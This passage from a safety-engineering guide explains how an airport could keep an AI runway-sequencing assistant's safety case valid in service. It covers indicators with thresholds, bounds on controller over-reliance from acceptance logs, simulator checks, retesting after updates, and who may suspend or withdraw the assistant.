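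An AI that keeps learning in service adds another source of change. The 61508 Association's *AI and Functional Safety* (2024) gives the example of a pipeline system that learns the normal range of flow, pressure and temperature. As the learning system adapts, the safety system may have to act more or less often and the rate of handovers may change, so assumptions about either hold only for a limited time. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want any declaration of assurance to depend on continued maintenance, with revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

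### Connecting the case to daily operation

The people who run a tower are rarely the engineers who wrote its assurance case. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) propose a way to connect the two groups' work. The designers mark each *operational claim point*, a place where their argument depends on what happens in service. The operator maintains a separate argument for each point, with its own evidence. Most points concern either an operating limit that somebody has to observe or evidence that could go out of date, for instance when experienced staff leave.

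For an insulin pump, the operational argument has to show that patients still use it as the design case assumes. Hospitals rely on written procedures and audits. At home, somebody checks every three months how children and newly diagnosed patients use the pump, and every 12 months how established patients use it. An airliner's emergency chute deploys when a door opens unless the crew has switched the door to manual. The design case relies on the crew doing this after every normal flight. The operational argument is that crews learn the procedure, rehearse it in a simulator and have a second person check it each time.

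The runway case needs an operational claim point on its limits of 5 km visibility and 30 movements an hour (both illustrative), because somebody has to notice when conditions go outside them. It needs another on the report of the trial with planted errors, to argue that today's controllers still resemble the ones who took part.

Some safety specialists would drop the safety case once a system is in service. Fenn and colleagues cite Acfield and Weaver, who prefer to check whether the barriers against an accident are in place. A list of barriers suits the way operational managers think and is much easier to use on a busy day. But the runway's spacing alarm might be listed as "working" with no sign that it takes the aircraft type from the same flight plan as the assistant. Someone can find that shared source by following the link back to the design argument.

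The method is still a proposal. Fenn and colleagues plan to evaluate it with designers and operators, and they have not yet developed a check for operational safeguards that fail together. At the airport, a short-staffed month could lead controllers to check less and leave nobody to read the logs.

### Scheduled reviews and early signals

An operational claim point is useful only if the designers know which assumptions they have made about people. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes how to find these assumptions and keep them up to date. Post, Woods and IJtsma warn that mistaken assumptions about how people interact with advanced technology often lead to breakdowns, and that some of a system's assumptions will stop being true during operation.

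Designers or evaluators use two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to assess how a design's characteristics help people anticipate events and stay in control in a variety of scenarios. This assessment reveals the claims about human interaction that the safety case needs, and the evaluators document the context in which the assumptions hold.

Evaluators might consider a hypothetical runway scenario in which a crew confirms its aircraft type late and the assistant then shortens the gap. They would ask how the controller could see the change coming and how the controller could stop it. If the only sign is that an alert disappears, the claim that controllers can anticipate the change holds only while they are looking at that part of the screen. The evaluators would record this as a condition of the claim.

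Evaluators repeat the process on a schedule to update the evidence, and between reviews they use it to detect signals that the case needs revision. The airport might schedule a review every six months and start an extra one if a new airline arrives with unfamiliar aircraft, or if several controllers make the same complaint. Signals can reveal a problem that could otherwise go unnoticed for months, but the airport still needs the schedule in case it chose the wrong signals.

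### Indicators that can refute a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each linked to a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a measurement beyond the threshold means the claim is false, but one within it doesn't show that the claim is true, because the indicator may miss some violations.

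The standard distinguishes *lagging* indicators, which count incidents that have already happened, from *leading* ones, which can give warning before a serious loss. It does not allow lagging indicators alone. In the runway example, an airport relying on them would wait 12 years on average for the first dangerous event, at the illustrative rate of 0.08 a year.

Example indicators in Koopman (2021) include how often a car enters the buffer zone around pedestrians, how often several sensors fail together, and the rate of defects in maintenance and inspection. These concern the vehicle and its upkeep, so the airport needs its own indicators for controllers. All figures in this table are illustrative.

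| Claim about the controllers | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reject at least 95% of orders that break the spacing | Planted errors missed in a half-yearly simulator check, with one error for each of 40 controllers | 5 or more | Suspend the assistant and reopen the claim |
| They accept at least 90% of orders that keep it | Rejections in a monthly random sample of 200 good orders | 30 or more | Interview the controllers and look for pointless reshuffles |
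| They notice at least 95% of the marks on unconfirmed aircraft types before they act | Marked orders in simulator sessions after which the controller can't say what the mark meant | Clearly more than 5% | Require a radio check of the type until the supplier has improved the mark |
| They can withdraw an order within 15 seconds | Time from alert to withdrawal, from the logs | Any case over 15 seconds | Review the case the same day; use the longest gap for every departure until somebody has explained it |
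| They can order traffic safely without the assistant | Spacing errors in monthly sessions with it switched off | Clearly more than before the assistant arrived | Add practice and cap traffic whenever the assistant is off |
| The orders they devise themselves are as safe as before | Spacing errors in orders that controllers changed | Clearly more than before the assistant arrived | Review what controllers do after they reject a suggestion |

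The last two rows need a baseline, which the airport has to collect before it introduces the assistant, because a year later the assistant will have affected every controller's habits.

The number of misses varies by chance, so a round can cross the threshold even when the claim is true. If controllers miss exactly 5% of planted errors, a round of 40 will reach the threshold of five misses about 5% of the time. That chance rises to 37% if they miss 10% of errors, and to 92% if they miss 20%. With a threshold of three misses, the airport would detect a 10% miss rate in more than three-quarters of rounds, but it would also get a false alarm in about a third of rounds when the true rate is 5%. A sensible compromise is to investigate at three misses and suspend at five.

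Ratiu and colleagues also list reasons to doubt any set of indicators. Nobody can annotate every claim in a large safety case, a leading indicator may not predict well, and the response may come too late. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs and no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, the set has a gap. Suppose an arriving crew has to break off a landing because of a bad order, while every measurement in the airport's table is within its limits. The safety team should record two findings, one about the order and one about the missing indicator.

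### What an acceptance log can prove

The log of accepted suggestions is the cheapest record the airport has. It can't show why a controller accepted an order, but with a known accuracy it sometimes proves that over-reliance is high. Consider this illustrative log, in which 90% of the suggestions were right in both months:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right suggestions | 900 | 900 |
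| Accepted suggestions | 850 | 970 |
| Fewest wrong suggestions that controllers could have accepted | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Most wrong suggestions that controllers could have accepted | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

In June, even if controllers accepted all 900 right suggestions, the other 70 acceptances must have been of wrong ones. In general,

*share of wrong suggestions accepted* ≥ (*acceptance rate* − *accuracy*) ÷ (1 − *accuracy*).

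For June this gives (0.97 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 70%. For January the result is negative, so the bound gives no information, and controllers could have accepted anywhere from none to all of the wrong suggestions. The earlier illustrative trial had the same accuracy and acceptance rate as January. Over-reliance there was 40%, but nobody could have calculated that from the totals.

The calculation holds only if the airport knows the assistant's accuracy and that accuracy has not changed. If an update in March had raised accuracy to 95%, the bound for June would fall to 40%. At 97%, it would fall to zero, because the 970 accepted suggestions could be the 970 right ones. A rise in acceptance after an update may therefore mean only that the assistant has improved.

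Splitting the log by condition can reveal over-reliance that the total hides. The assistant in the earlier example is right about 97% of the time overall but only 80% just after a change of runway direction. Suppose, for illustration, that controllers accept 97.2% of its suggestions in steady wind and 95% after a change. Overall acceptance is then also about 97%, so the bound for the whole log is uninformative. For the period after a change, the bound is (0.95 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 75%, which means controllers accept at least 75% of the wrong suggestions.

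The bound is little help with rare, dangerous errors. If 1 order in 1,000 breaks the spacing, controllers would have to accept more than 99.9% of orders before the bound rose above zero, and a tiny mistake in the accuracy figure would change the answer completely. For these errors, the airport should check individual orders after the flights have left. The aircraft's true type is then on record, so separate software can work out whether each order kept the required spacing, and the team can directly count the bad orders that controllers accepted.

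### Four ways to look for missed errors

Direct counts still leave a gap, because few bad orders occur and the count shows nothing about conditions that haven't arisen lately. The airport can combine four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates | Very low, since the log exists already | A fall may mean a better assistant or less checking |
| Near-miss reports | Low, but somebody has to read and follow up each one | Controllers can't report errors they didn't notice, and may hide ones that embarrass them |
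| Planted test cases in live work | High, because something must stop each planted error from taking effect | Testers can plant only errors that are safe to plant, and staff may learn to spot them |
| Periodic simulator checks | Moderate to high, in simulator time and replacement staff | Controllers expect trouble and catch more than they would in the tower |

Override rates are most useful for detecting sudden changes. If rejections halve in a month with no update and no change in traffic, the team should ask why. It shouldn't set a target for the rate, because controllers who know that managers want 10% of suggestions rejected can easily reject enough to meet it.

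Near-miss reports are the best of the four for finding problems nobody thought of. Their number is hard to interpret because it rises both when work becomes more dangerous and when people become more willing to report. The airport should read the reports for their content and use other evidence to estimate rates.

Planting test cases in live work comes closest to testing people under normal conditions. In airport security, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. This works because missing a planted image does no harm. A planted order in a live tower could distract the controller from real aircraft, even if software stopped it from reaching the approach controller, so the runway's planted errors belong in the simulator. If controllers fail the check there even when they expect trouble, the airport has strong grounds to act.

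### Updates that should force a retest

An update can make the assistant more accurate and the team less safe, even if controllers check as carefully as before. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 1,000 suggestions. Eighty come just after a change of runway direction, when controllers have learned to be careful and catch 90% of them. The other 20 come at ordinary times, when controllers catch 40%, so 8 + 12 = 20 errors get through. The new version makes 60 errors in 1,000 suggestions, but 10 come after a runway change and 50 at ordinary times. If controllers catch the same percentages as before, 1 + 30 = 31 errors get through.

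The airport should therefore ask of every update whether it could change what the assistant suggests, what the controller sees, or what happens if the controller does nothing. An illustrative policy might look like this:

| Change | What to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| Security patch or spelling correction | A replay of recorded traffic to confirm that nothing else has changed |
| New or retrained model | The replay, then a trial with errors that the new version really makes |
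| New source of data | The hazard analysis for that source, and tests with wrong data |
| New alert, mark or explanation | Simulator sessions that measure over-reliance and under-reliance |
| New default, such as sending an order unless the controller objects | The design review, hazard analysis and full validation, followed by a new decision from the regulator |
| Fewer staff or a higher traffic limit | Simulator sessions at the new workload |

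The change in the last row involves no software, but a change like Uber's cut from two operators to one can undermine a claim about the operator as much as a new model can. An assistant that learned continuously would have no fixed version to test. The airport could require the supplier to switch off learning in the tower and release what the assistant has learned as a numbered update. This is one way to provide the configuration control that Kapusta and colleagues call for.

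UL 4600 requires the analysis of an update's effect on safety to consider whether the indicators need updating too. The developer must also link each indicator's data to the configuration that produced it. Without that link, 20 months of clean records might look like strong support for an assistant that has had five versions, when the current one has run for only four months. Philip Koopman and William Widen similarly find it problematic to add up automated vehicles' miles across several software upgrades, in an article published with the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal's *Editorial to the 2024 Winter Issue* (2024).

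They also warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the developer can reverse it, because every vehicle has the same computer driver. An airport with one runway can reduce this risk by first running a new version in the background, where software compares its suggestions with the old version's. Controllers don't see the new version's suggestions, so this can expose bad suggestions but not over-reliance, and it doesn't replace the trial. The supplier should also keep the old version ready to restore.

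### Who may restrict or withdraw the assistant

A crossed threshold becomes a finding and is rated and fixed in the same way as one from a trial. But the assistant is now handling real aircraft, so somebody must decide at once whether it stays on. Ratiu and colleagues write that a vehicle operator can lower the speed, keep the vehicles out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. The equivalents at the runway are using the longest gap for every departure, disabling the assistant after changes of runway direction, and withdrawing it entirely.

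Fenn and colleagues hope that operational claim points will make it clearer who is responsible for what when the designer hands a system over to the operator. The invented airport might divide responsibility this way. The controller on duty can stop using the assistant at any time without asking anyone. The tower manager can restrict or suspend it, and must do so when an indicator reaches its suspension threshold. The supplier can withdraw a faulty version. The regulator can withdraw permission to use the assistant.

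Restarting the assistant should be harder than stopping it. If the manager who suspended it could restore it alone, an afternoon of delays might lead them to do so before anyone had found the cause. The airport could require agreement to the restart from the safety team and, where a claim in the case has failed, from the authority that accepted the risk.

Regulators also need to see service data regularly. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, describes a process for monitoring automated vehicles in Great Britain. The process is meant to compare the vehicles' performance with the safety case that the manufacturer submitted for approval, set out any remedial action, and find limitations in the approval scheme itself. It assigns responsibility for each task, from developing safety targets to placing new requirements on the manufacturer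 or operator.

Withdrawing the assistant has its own risks, because controllers who have relied on it for a year must suddenly sequence the traffic alone. The airport should cut movements for the first few days, perhaps from 30 an hour to 20 (illustrative), and should set that figure in advance.

### What published experience offers so far

Publications from 2025 and 2026 describe more methods than results from service. Post and colleagues presented their process on 12 February at the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026* (2026). The programme also lists a talk on safety cases that change during operation, for robots that work alongside people.

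Accident investigators still have trouble getting the records they need. A 2026 workshop abstract published by UCLA argues that investigations of failed driving automation should combine the vehicle's recordings with the manufacturer's operational data, the software and configuration history, the safety case and an independent technical assessment. The airport can easily prepare for an investigation by storing each suggestion with the software version, the input data and what was on the controller's screen.

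Tesla's 2023 recall is a better-documented case of a remedy in service, and the regulator reopened the question after the fix. Koopman and Widen also cite Goodall's analysis of cars with an automation feature. Among early adopters, the estimated crash rate after adjustment was 11% higher with the feature on than off. The cars still looked much safer than the average American vehicle because they had newer safety equipment. The airport could similarly credit the assistant with the effect of a better ground radar if it installed both in the same month. Incidents might fall overall even if the assistant was causing some, so the airport should introduce the two at different times or compare periods with the assistant on and off under the same radar.

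None of these sources measures how quickly controllers, drivers or pilots come to over-rely on an assistant over several years, so the airport has no established interval to copy for its reviews. It could begin with a simulator check every three months and move to the half-yearly schedule only after several rounds without a decline.
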